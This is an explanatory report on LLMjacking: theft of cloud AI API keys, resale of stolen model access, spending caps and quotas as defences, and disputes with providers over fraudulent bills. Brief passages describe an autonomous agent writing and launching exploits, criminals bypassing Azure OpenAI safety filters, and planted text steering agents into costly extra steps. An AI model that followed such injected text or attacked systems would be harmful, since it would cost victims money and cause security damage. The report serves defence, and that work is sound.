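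Free access would make a difference to attacks on many targets, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an automated attack makes 500 model calls per target, each with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Claude 2's early 2024 prices, that would cost $26 per target, which almost any criminal could afford. Attacking 10,000 targets would cost $260,000, which is worth spending only if enough of them yield something valuable. If somebody else pays for the tokens, the attacker can try all 10,000 even if only a handful of attacks succeed.

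Some recent attacks have reached that kind of scale or autonomy, but it is often unclear whether they ran on stolen access. In September, GTIG had not seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets. By mid-November it had, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). A system called exploit_agent compared the code of web applications before and after a security update to find the flaw that the update fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it without human help. Its server also held data stolen from victims. A comment in a settings file marked the system's API keys for use in automated attacks, but the article does not say the keys were stolen.

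The same article mentions a botnet, a network of computers under one operator's control, that used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours. At 6 cents a call, as in the two thefts Wiz traced, each million calls would cost $60,000. Many criminals could not afford that, but the calls may have come from a reseller's customers rather than an attack.

The campaign that Amazon disrupted on 5 November best fits Hultquist's argument. Its agents collected API keys, which Cybernews said funded a month of autonomous cybercrime.

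| Case | Did the AI run on hijacked access? | Did it attack real targets? |
|---|---|---|
| September intrusion (ITmedia) | Yes | No attack on other organisations reported |
| UNC6508 (Ticong) | Suspected | The group did, but the models' role is unknown |
| Tool seen in June (Clark) | Yes, an exposed server | No, only practice systems |
| Blocked attempt (Zenity) | Yes, an exposed server | Yes, without success |
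| D1337-KAIROS (TechRadar) | Not stated for the backdoor's model | It ran commands on a compromised system |
| exploit_agent (Help Net Security) | Not stated | Yes |
| Amazon's autumn case (Cybernews) | Yes | Yes, though not every listed target was breached |

None of these cases shows that the operators needed hijacked access to afford their attack. Even for Amazon's case, Cybernews gives no bill to compare with what the operators could have paid. The developer of the tool Sysdig saw may have saved very little by using someone else's server, because the models the tool requested included OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o mini and an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. State-backed espionage groups could presumably pay for models too, and may value concealment more than the savings.

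Hultquist's argument about incentives is still sound. ITmedia reports that cost has become the main obstacle for attackers who want to use powerful models. That gives them good reason to steal access. But Intezer lists other ways to avoid the cost, including free public services and exposed servers, so better protection of corporate keys would make large automated campaigns more expensive without stopping them.

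### Attacks meant to inflate the bill

Resellers and hackers run up charges because they want the model's answers. An attacker could also generate useless requests to make the victim pay, perhaps out of a grudge or to support an extortion demand. CrowdStrike's Cost Harvesting category is meant for such attacks.

An attacker's motive is hard to establish. CrowdStrike's May case looks like resale, because someone who only wanted to hurt the victim would not need to serve customers. Resale also pushes the bill far above normal, so a count of Cost Harvesting based on unusual charges could include attackers who did not care how much the victim lost.

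One of Google's cases is more ambiguous. The attacker who kept creating and deleting service accounts also chose premium models and watched the victim's bill to monitor what Google, quoted by TechRadar, called the "financial impact". That could mean the attacker wanted to cause a loss, but a reseller also has reason to watch the bill, because a sudden large charge may lead the owner to revoke the credential. A demand for money or a long run of pointless requests would be better evidence of intent, and TechRadar mentions neither.

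Attackers can also inflate a bill without stolen credentials, by asking a company's public chatbot for very long answers or setting it problems that make the model reason at length before it replies. Security specialists call this a denial-of-wallet attack. At $25 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs 5 cents, so 2 million such answers would add $100,000 to the bill. An attacker would have to automate the requests, and a limit on each visitor's use would slow the attack. Agents that read web pages or email may be easier to exploit, because a stranger can plant text there that leads the agent through many unnecessary steps, each using more tokens.

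None of the incidents that Google, CrowdStrike and Sysdig have described is a denial-of-wallet attack. The closest cases involve people who get customer-support chatbots to write code for them. This also costs the company money, but they do it to get the code rather than to run up the bill.

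## Which defences stop the attack or limit the loss

Google's recommendations cover credential theft, the takeover of cloud accounts and the spending that follows, because no single control would have stopped every attack it investigated. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant advises companies to start by watching for changes to AI accounts and services. That is a good starting point for a company that uses little AI, but one that uses AI every day will depend more on spending limits, since an intruder there can use models that are already switched on.

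### Protecting the credentials

A secret scanner searches code for strings that look like keys. Google recommends running one automatically on code repositories, Infor.pl reports. It works best when it checks code before developers upload it and blocks any file that contains a key. Intruders tried Entro Security's leaked keys within minutes, while a nightly scan would find a leaked key about 12 hours later on average. Scanners miss keys in unfamiliar formats and those that an infostealer copies from a laptop. Developers also have to deal with some false alarms, and revoking a leaked key can break any program that still uses it.

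Google also recommends managing keys centrally and replacing them regularly. Unit 42 advises companies to move from long-term keys to short-lived credentials, which are a stronger defence. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. With a credential that lasts an hour, the average is about 30 minutes. Short-lived credentials don't help if the thief controls an account that can issue new ones, as the attacker in CrowdStrike's May case did. Developers may also have to change older programs to request them.

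Unit 42 suggests allowing access only from the company's own network where possible, so that a copied key won't work on a reseller's server. An intruder who sends requests from inside the victim's cloud could still get through, and staff who work elsewhere would need a connection to the company network. Unit 42 also recommends tightly controlling development environments to keep out malicious packages. One way is to wait to install new package versions until others have had time to examine them, though this can delay security fixes.

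Google recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for human logins to identity systems, cloud consoles and developer platforms. A common version uses a hardware key, a small device that responds only to the real site, so a fake login page can't collect a usable code. Collier said in Warsaw that a few simple decisions, above all this one, could reduce the risk quickly and significantly.

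That may be too optimistic for LLMjacking, because many of the credentials in Google's cases belonged to programs, which never have to pass the hardware check. A hardware key would not have protected the people who gave UNC6993 their session tokens either. Shorter sessions would limit the damage, but staff would have to log in more often.

### Keeping intruders away from the models

Google advises companies to give each account only the permissions its job requires. If a service account that saves backups can't create keys or enable new services, a thief who steals its key doesn't get access to AI. Limiting permissions doesn't protect an account whose job is to run AI models. It also slows down developers, who have to ask for permissions they didn't expect to need.

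Administrators still need broad rights. Unit 42 recommends reviewing every privileged account that can add resources or change spending limits, since an intruder who controls one can remove the limits and switch off alerts and logging. The accounts that run a company's models should therefore not be able to change its spending cap.

Google also recommends blocking AI services wherever a company does not need them. The block is strongest when it covers the whole organisation and the administrator of a single project can't remove it. For a company with no AI projects, this is probably the most worthwhile of the defences, because it inconveniences no one until an employee wants to try a model and has to request an exception.

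An intruder could still rent machines on the company's account and install a model there. Sugue reports that Google recommends scanning cloud environments for unapproved AI tools, which might reveal such a model. For AI services that are open to the internet, Sysdig recommends keeping an inventory, requiring authentication and limiting the rate of requests.

A company that allows AI in some projects can set an alarm that goes off if someone enables it in another. The alarm needs an up-to-date list of approved projects, or every new prototype will set it off. Someone also has to respond at night and at weekends. The alarm won't detect an intruder who uses models the company has already enabled.

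### Separate keys and quotas

Google recommends separate API keys for different models and environments, such as testing and live use. If the key for a company's website assistant works only for the small, cheap model it needs, a thief can't use that key to sell access to the most expensive models. But the company has more keys to manage, and developers have to request access to try another model. An intruder who can create new keys can also get around the restriction.

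A quota slows the spending even if nobody notices the theft. Google recommends setting one for each model, because the same number of tokens costs far more on some models than on others. A quota of 100 million tokens an hour allows $500 of spending an hour at an average price of $5 per million tokens, and $4,500 at the $45 average that Sysdig used for Claude 3 Opus. A company can set the quota to zero for any expensive model it never uses.

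Some quotas now take spending into account. Google added a section on spend-based rate limits to the Gemini API documentation on 23 June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). The limits depend on the customer's billing history, and requests that exceed them receive an error.

Quotas can cause the company's own requests to fail during busy periods. A quota high enough for the busiest hour of the year leaves a thief plenty of unused quota at other times. Quotas also have to cover a whole project or organisation, not just each account.

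A company can also set spending limits on an AI gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Budgets and Spend Limits* describes one that can cap spending by team, project, API key or team member. Unit 42 recommends combining a gateway with a system that verifies each program's identity, so that the company can connect every request to a known source. Unit 42's parent company sells such a gateway, but the advice is reasonable. The main weakness is that a gateway counts only the requests that pass through it, so a thief who has the provider's key can bypass it. A thief who takes over the gateway may also be able to raise the limits.

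### Budget alerts, spending caps and late billing data

According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, customers can choose a budget that only sends alerts or one that also enforces a spending cap. With a cap, Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the chosen amount, then pauses the service. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for them.

Alerts and caps depend on how quickly the provider can calculate a customer's spending. Google Cloud usually reports actual costs within a day, but it can take longer. An alert based on those figures could therefore arrive long after an eight-hour attack has ended.

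Google uses faster cost estimates to enforce its caps on AI services. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says these caps trigger within minutes. Google's documentation warns that enforcement is not instant and that customers must pay for any overrun. The estimates also ignore discounts and credits, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $10,000 cap would lose the service when the real cost reached $8,000.

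Project spending caps on the Gemini API have a delay of up to about ten minutes, according to Google's *Billing* guide. Long-running work, such as an agent session, can also push spending above the cap. *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, called the ten-minute delay an unacceptable risk for small developers because it could cost them thousands of dollars.

A ten-minute delay can cost $2,000, but only if charges are building up at $12,000 an hour. Charges on METR's stolen key averaged about $1,200 an hour, so the same delay would have cost about $200.

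An alert also needs to reach someone likely to recognise an attack. Juma tells ITWeb that security staff should review billing data alongside finance staff, because they are more likely to see a jump in costs as a sign of stolen credentials. Google Cloud sends its spending-cap emails to billing administrators and project owners, and customers can't change the recipients. A security team with neither role needs someone to forward the emails.

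### A worked example

Suppose an attacker runs up $125,000 an hour from the start, reaching $1 million in eight hours. This is the fastest possible reading of the Jet Night incident. Suppose also that the company had spent nothing on AI that month before the attack, and that it stops the attack as soon as someone notices. All these figures are illustrative.

| Defence | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
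| Alert that someone reads after eight hours | 8 × $125,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10,000 cap, enforced ten minutes late | $10,000 + $125,000 ÷ 6 | About $30,800 |
| Quota of $500 an hour, noticed after eight hours | 8 × $500 | $4,000 |
| Quota of $500 an hour, unnoticed for 30 days | 720 × $500 | $360,000 |
| The quota and the cap together | $10,000 + $500 ÷ 6 | About $10,100 |

The attacker reaches the $10,000 cap in just under five minutes. Most of the loss in that row comes from the ten-minute delay, which adds about $20,800. Lowering the cap to $1,000 would save only $9,000.

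The quota gives the best result if someone notices the theft the same day. After about 62 hours, the loss with only the quota exceeds the loss with only the cap, and it keeps growing. Using both works well because the quota limits spending to $500 an hour, so the ten-minute delay costs only about $83. The alert is still worth having because it could lead someone to the stolen credential before the cap stops the service.

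### What the providers offer

Spending caps on the big cloud platforms are fairly new. Google Cloud says many companies had to build their own cut-offs, which took drastic steps such as disconnecting the account's payment method. Google opened its cloud spending caps to all customers as a public preview on 28 July 2026.

Other providers changed their controls at about the same time. Torii, which sells software for managing company subscriptions, reports that OpenAI restored hard limits for projects and organisations on 22 July. Amazon added cost controls to Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents, on 6 August. Those controls might not apply to an intruder who calls Bedrock's models directly.

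| Provider | Main controls | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Monthly cap on one service in one project; budget alerts | November 2026 |
| Gemini API | Project caps, automatic account caps and prepaid credit | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Hard limits for projects and organisations | July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Cost controls for AgentCore | August 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Token quotas; budget alerts that can trigger restrictions on an account | 2025 |
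| Microsoft Azure | Token quotas; budget alerts that do not stop use | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Prepaid credit; monthly limits for accounts and workspaces | 2025 |

The 2025 entries may be out of date, because the other providers changed so much in 2026. In 2025, Amazon updated its budget data up to three times a day, so even an automatic restriction could take effect hours late. Azure had a true spending limit for some credit-based accounts, but not for ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts.

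Google Cloud's caps cover the Gemini API, its enterprise AI platform and two services for running programs. Each cap applies to one service in one project, so a company with 40 projects would need 80 caps to cover both AI services in all of them. The company can create the caps automatically, but a new project started by an intruder may not have one. Customers who buy Google Cloud through a reseller can't use these caps.

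The Gemini API's account caps apply automatically, which helps companies that haven't set a limit themselves. The caps start at $250 a month for new paying accounts and rise to $2,000, then to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. Google sets the cap based on the account's age and its total spending on all Google Cloud products. A company that has paid Google over $1,000 for storage could therefore have a Gemini cap of at least $20,000 without ever having used Gemini, though $20,000 is still far below $1 million.

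Customers who pay by invoice cannot use the Gemini API's account caps or project caps. Many large companies pay this way, so some of the customers with the most to lose may lack this protection. They may be able to use Google Cloud's own budget caps instead, since Google Cloud does not list invoiced accounts among the exclusions for those caps.

Prepaid credit can also limit the loss. *Feature Request* asked Google for a system like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has begun moving Gemini developers to one. When the credit runs out, every key on the billing account stops working, although a delay can leave the balance slightly negative. Customers can hold up to $5,000 in credit. Optional automatic top-ups would let a thief keep spending unless the customer sets a monthly limit on them.

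Torii points out that each provider can cap only the spending it bills for. A company that buys models from four providers needs a limit with each, and a thief who steals its keys from a shared gateway could spend up to all four limits.

### When a cap stops the company's own service

The main objection to hard caps is that they can shut down a service a company's customers rely on. When Google announced the Gemini account caps that began in April 2026, Donald, a customer on its developer forum, asked why Google couldn't just let customers pay. The complaint is partly fair, because when an account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API in all the linked projects until the next month, though customers can request a higher limit.

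A company can reduce this risk by setting limits for each project or model. Google Cloud's caps leave other projects and services running, and Nambi suggests using them in test or development environments. A leaked test key would then have a low limit, while the live service could have a much higher one. Quotas for each model can restrict use of an expensive model while leaving a cheaper one available to customers.

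This works well for test projects, but if a thief steals the key for the live service, the cap will stop that service too. The company has to decide in advance how large a bill it would accept to avoid an outage. A service that normally costs $20,000 a month might have a cap of $60,000. Google Cloud would send the first email at $30,000, giving staff a chance to investigate before the service stops.

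The company also needs a plan for restarting the service. Google Cloud lets an authorised employee lift a cap with one click, but the service can take up to an hour to recover. The cap will not trigger again that month unless someone raises its amount. Anyone who lifts it before revoking the stolen credential removes the protection while the thief still has access. Caps also reset on the first of each month, so a theft that begins on the 30th could use up two months' allowances in a few days.

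### Why growth in AI use hides theft

Unit 42 recommends alerts for drastic changes from a company's usual level of use. That level is hard to define when legitimate use is growing fast.

Suppose a company spends $3,000 a day on AI in September and $6,000 in October. An alert set at 50% above September's average would go off every day in October, even without a thief. If the company raises the threshold to $12,000 to leave room for growth, a thief could add almost $6,000 a day in October without triggering it.

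AI spending also fluctuates with the number of tokens, the prices of different models and the use of specialised hardware, according to heise online's *Google Cloud hits the brakes on AI costs*. A team that switches its coding agent to a more expensive model can double its bill overnight, and someone looking only at the total could not tell this from theft.

Google's early anomaly alerts, introduced on the same day as its cloud spending caps, estimate each project's expected daily costs from its history, including seasonal patterns. They look for unusual costs before the actual figures are ready and list the three billing items that contributed most to the rise. This should help with sudden jumps, but a new project has little history to compare against, and a thief who increases use slowly may look like a growing team.

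Companies can spot misuse more easily by comparing AI costs with the work they pay for. If a support assistant answers 10% more questions but its bill doubles, the company should find out why. This comparison may not reveal a reseller who spreads customers' requests over dozens of stolen keys. The company would have a better chance of noticing requests to a model it never uses or a key that nobody there created.

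## Who pays the fraudulent bill

Even a working spending cap lets some fraudulent charges through, and a customer without one may owe far more. Google Cloud's standard terms make the customer responsible for the whole amount. Google has still cancelled some of these bills, including one for about $18,000, but the customers often had to argue for days or weeks first.

### What the contract requires

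Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider protects the data centres, machines and network, while the customer protects its own data and decides who can get into the account. A company that rents bare machines has more to secure than one that uses a finished application, but both are responsible for protecting their API keys, since Google Cloud says in its guide that "customers always remain responsible for their access policies and data".

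Google Cloud's 2020 terms of service made the customer responsible for "the security of its passwords for the Account" and for "any use of its Account". A newer version, which Google Cloud has published in Indonesian, also requires the customer to protect keys for Google's APIs. The clause makes no exception for use by a thief. A large company may have negotiated different terms.

Google says shared responsibility does not do enough to help customers and prefers to speak of "shared fate", under which it offers secure starting configurations, clearer advice and help with buying insurance. Google's guide contains no promise to share the cost of a theft, though the phrase might lead a customer to expect one. Collier's explanation of shared fate in Warsaw, as reported by Infor.pl, divides the work as shared responsibility does, with the provider securing the data centres and the customer looking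 after logins.

The guide concedes that responsibility is hard to define once an incident has begun. It lists stolen credentials as one possible cause and says many incidents need close support from the provider. A customer asking for a refund could reasonably quote this passage, though it is not contractually binding.

### The Mexican developers' bill

The best-known dispute is over an $82,314 Gemini bill charged to the three developers in Mexico, who normally spent about $180 a month. Maruccia dates the misuse to 11 and 12 February 2026 and says most of it involved Gemini 3 Pro text and image models. The developers deleted the key, switched off the Gemini API, turned on two-factor authentication and asked Google for help.

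The Google representative who expected the charges to stand referred the developers to the shared responsibility model. The developers said paying even a third of the bill, about $27,400, could bankrupt them. According to Tom's Hardware, they filed a cybercrime report with the FBI and planned to ask Google for goodwill credits.

It isn't clear how the thief got the key. Some people online claimed the developers had uploaded it to a public site such as GitHub, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it. If it was one of the older keys that had gained access to Gemini, Google would bear much more of the blame.

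The developers argued that Google should automatically stop an account, or check with its owner, when spending becomes this abnormal. They usually spent about $6 a day, while the thief averaged about $41,000 a day, nearly 7,000 times as much. If Google had set a freeze at $1,800, ten times the account's normal monthly bill, the thief would have reached it in just over an hour at that average rate. Even if the freeze had taken effect ten minutes late, the loss would have been about $2,100.

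Neither side seems to have published how the dispute ended, so the developers' final loss could be anything from nothing to the full reported charge of $82,314.

### Refunds in other cases

Google has refunded some customers after first refusing. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes what happened to Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps job applicants prepare for interviews. Danan used Google Maps and had never paid more than $50 a month. In March he received an email about a $3,000 charge, and another $5,000 charge followed within five minutes, while he was still looking for the cause. The total reached $10,138, nearly all of it for generating video and images, which his company had never done.

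Google told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund. After The Register published Johnson's article in May, Google reimbursed both Danan and Isuru Fonseka, the other customer who had spoken on the record. Publicity probably helped, so customers whose cases get no press coverage may find it harder to get a refund.

The Australian founder of Agentic Labs also got an $18,391 bill cancelled, according to Highload's *Прокинувся в боргах*. The founder had left an old AI project running on a public web address with the key stored inside it. An outsider sent more than 60,000 requests to the project, which attached the key to each one, so the outsider never needed to see the key. The founder spent several days getting past automated replies before reaching a person at Google.

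Mein-MMO's *Er ging ganz normal schlafen* describes what is almost certainly the same case, with the amounts in Australian dollars. Google waived A$25,672.86 and refunded A$9,800 that it had already collected over five payment attempts. A customer may therefore have to pay before disputing the charges.

Others say they are still waiting. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer wrote on Google's developer forum that thieves had used a forgotten key from 2018. The customer had bought Google Cloud through a legitimate reseller, which had held back the invoice during the dispute. The reseller said it could no longer do so because Google had already taken the $19,000 from its credit line. If the customer can't pay, the reseller may bear the loss.

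The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes another customer, who said that Google detected $975 of fraud and sent one email at 11 p.m., that the bill then grew to $18,596, and that five support agents refused to help. The same article says Cybernews found no developer who had received a refund. Google did later reimburse some customers, but these complaints are too few and one-sided to show how often that happens.

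Google may also refund only part of a charge. In *Following up on closed billing bug thread*, a developer said Google's support staff had taken 90% off an $8,367 charge and called this the maximum. That charge came from a confirmed fault in Google's billing, not from theft. The founder of Agentic Labs, who had left a key on a public service, got the whole bill cancelled. If both accounts are accurate, the size of a refund does not depend simply on who was at fault.

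### What Google changed

Google announced spending caps for the Gemini API on 16 March 2026, about a month after the theft in the Mexican case, but the timing does not prove that the theft was the reason. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) instead connects the announcement to a billing error in August 2025, which had left some developers with bills of more than $70,000 for images they never generated.

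The new limits did not always hold. The founder of Agentic Labs had set a spending cap of $1,400, and the account had a separate automatic limit of $2,000. During the attack, the attacker's spending pushed the account's total past $1,000, so Google automatically moved it to a tier with a limit of at least $20,000. After reimbursing Danan and Fonseka, Google said it would keep raising limits automatically. Automatic increases are convenient for a growing business, but Google could at least exclude the past few days' spending when deciding whether to raise a limit.

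Restrictions on old keys came too late for some victims. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a family that runs a tyre shop in Brazil described a $14,000 bill. The charges came nine days before Google was due to fully enforce its restrictions on 19 June. The billing data took ten hours to appear.

By November, Google Cloud's spending caps had left preview, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026), but customers still had to pay for any overrun. Google could have absorbed that cost, since a delay in its own system causes the overrun. It does not appear to have published a general rule on refunds for stolen AI use, so customers depend on its discretion.

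### The dispute over who should pay

The providers' best argument is that only the customer can protect its keys. Google can't see that a developer has pasted a key into a private document or installed an infostealer with a pirated game. It told Johnson that the problem affects the whole industry and that the vast majority of incidents come from compromised credentials, such as keys leaked on GitHub. If providers refunded every fraudulent charge, some customers would take less care. Others might sell access to their own accounts and then report the keys stolen.

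A refund costs the provider money. It ran the chips and paid for the electricity, and it may owe money to another company whose model the thief used.

However, the cost to the provider is normally lower than the bill, because the price includes a profit margin. If running the models cost 40% of the list price, a figure assumed here for illustration, waiving a $1 million bill would cost the provider $400,000. Collecting it in full would earn the provider a $600,000 profit from a crime against its customer. A provider could charge only its costs, but at 40% the Mexican developers would still have owed about $33,000, and they feared that paying even a third of their bill would bankrupt them.

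Customers argue that the provider sees abnormal use first, while they may wait hours for billing data. The provider also decides how new keys work, whether a cap is on by default and when a limit rises. Dark Reading's *Why Shared Fate Is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk* says customers are often unsure who should adjust the default settings, and that putting more of the burden on them won't fix the problem. Danan's complaint is stronger because Google's instructions were to put the Maps key on a public page.

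The customer is usually best placed to prevent the theft, so it makes sense for the customer to bear some of the loss. But once spending reaches many times its normal level, the provider can stop it most easily. A fair rule could make the customer pay up to a set multiple of its usual bill and the provider absorb the rest, unless the customer had chosen a higher limit. The provider would then have a financial reason to stop fraudulent use quickly.

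### Comparison with payment cards

Payment card law already divides losses in roughly this way. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and many card companies charge nothing. Card companies and shops bear most of the remaining loss, so they have good reason to look for and block suspicious purchases. The protection also covers business cards, although a company with ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

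The Mexican developers' bill shows how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Developers' share of the $82,314 |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud's terms as written | $82,314 |
| Google charges only its costs (assumed to be 40%) | About $32,900 |
| Liability up to ten times the usual monthly bill | $1,800 |
| The US limit for credit cards | $50 |

The $50 limit might be too generous for API keys. A business can use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens in a day, so a false claim of theft could be very profitable. The provider would also find it hard to tell a thief from a careless employee. But card companies face false claims too, and they investigate suspicious ones without making every customer pay for fraud.

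A card's protection may not cover a fraudulent AI bill. The thief used the API key, not the card, and the customer had authorised the provider to charge that card for use of the account, so the bank may see a valid charge from a known supplier. The family in Brazil filed a dispute with its bank as a precaution but said it would rather settle the matter with Google.

### The large corporate bills

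Much less is known about who paid the largest bills. Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security mention neither a refund nor a final payment in their reports on Google's $1 million cases, and Unit 42 also describes its own cases by the amounts charged. No published figure shows how much any of these companies lost.

A large company probably has a better chance of a refund than three developers do. It may have its own account manager and lawyers, and a provider that expects $20 million a year from a customer has good reason not to risk that business over a disputed $1 million. But the provider could argue that a large company should have had better security. Settlements may be confidential, so the lack of reported refunds is not evidence that the companies paid in full.

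A victim can also have costs that no refund covers, such as hiring investigators and replacing every exposed key. Prateek Bhajanka, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in *AI Token Jacking* (Bhushan, 2026), warns that if someone uses stolen access for cyberattacks or espionage, investigators will trace the activity to the company that bought the subscription. The company may then have to spend time and money showing that someone else was responsible.

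### Insurance

Cyber insurance may cover only part of a fraudulent AI bill, or none of it. Policies usually focus on costs such as investigating a break-in, restoring data and replacing lost income. Some also cover stolen computing or communications services, under headings such as "cryptojacking" or "service fraud", but often up to a much lower limit. If a policy had an overall limit of $5 million but a limit of $100,000 for stolen services, a company with a $1 million bill would still have to pay $900,000 itself.

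Coverage also depends on the policy's definitions. A clause limited to secret cryptocurrency mining would not cover stolen tokens. One that requires a break-in to the company's own computers might exclude a key copied from a public website. The insurer may also expect the company to ask the provider for a refund before filing a claim.

Google helps its cloud customers buy insurance through its Risk Protection Program, a collaboration with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz. According to Google Cloud, customers can use a tool to assess their security and send the results to the insurers for a quote. Google's description does not mention fraudulent AI charges, so a customer would have to check the policy to see whether it covers them.

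Google has made a more direct promise for cryptomining. In June 2023 it said it would reimburse victims up to $1 million if they subscribed to a paid security service, Security Command Center Premium, and the service failed to detect the attack (Weiss, 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*). This is a useful precedent for LLMjacking because Google agreed to pay when its own detection failed. It also shows that a provider can attach conditions to refunds, which weakens the argument that they would make customers careless.

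### Legal action against resellers

Victims could in theory recover their money from the thieves, but someone has to identify the thieves first. The best-known attempt is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used API keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service, built software to get around the safety filters and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images.

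The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's claims about what the defendants did are allegations, and the court did not rule on them when it issued the early seizure order.

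Taking down a reseller's website can protect future victims. It does less for a company that already has a bill, because the plaintiff in the case was Microsoft, not the customers whose keys the group allegedly stole. Even a customer who won damages might struggle to collect them from someone in another country. The resellers may not have the money, since they sell access for a small fraction of what it costs the victim.

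### Google's commercial interest

Google has several interests in this dispute. It sells the AI models and cloud accounts that thieves hijack, so it collects money from fraudulent use of its services unless it waives the bill. It also sells protection against break-ins and help after them. The page where Google Threat Intelligence Group published its November report includes an invitation to contact Mandiant's consultants.

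This is a reason to be careful with the report's emphasis on customers' mistakes, but not a good reason to dismiss its cases, since the report also draws attention to a risk of using Google's own products. Most of the advice asks customers to protect credentials, restrict accounts and set limits. That is sensible, but it also suits Google, whose terms make customers liable for the consequences if they don't.

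Google has not always described such charges the same way. Its researchers called the charges at Mandiant's clients "fraudulent", but its support staff told Danan they had found no evidence of fraud in $10,138 of video and image generation on an account that had previously used only Maps.
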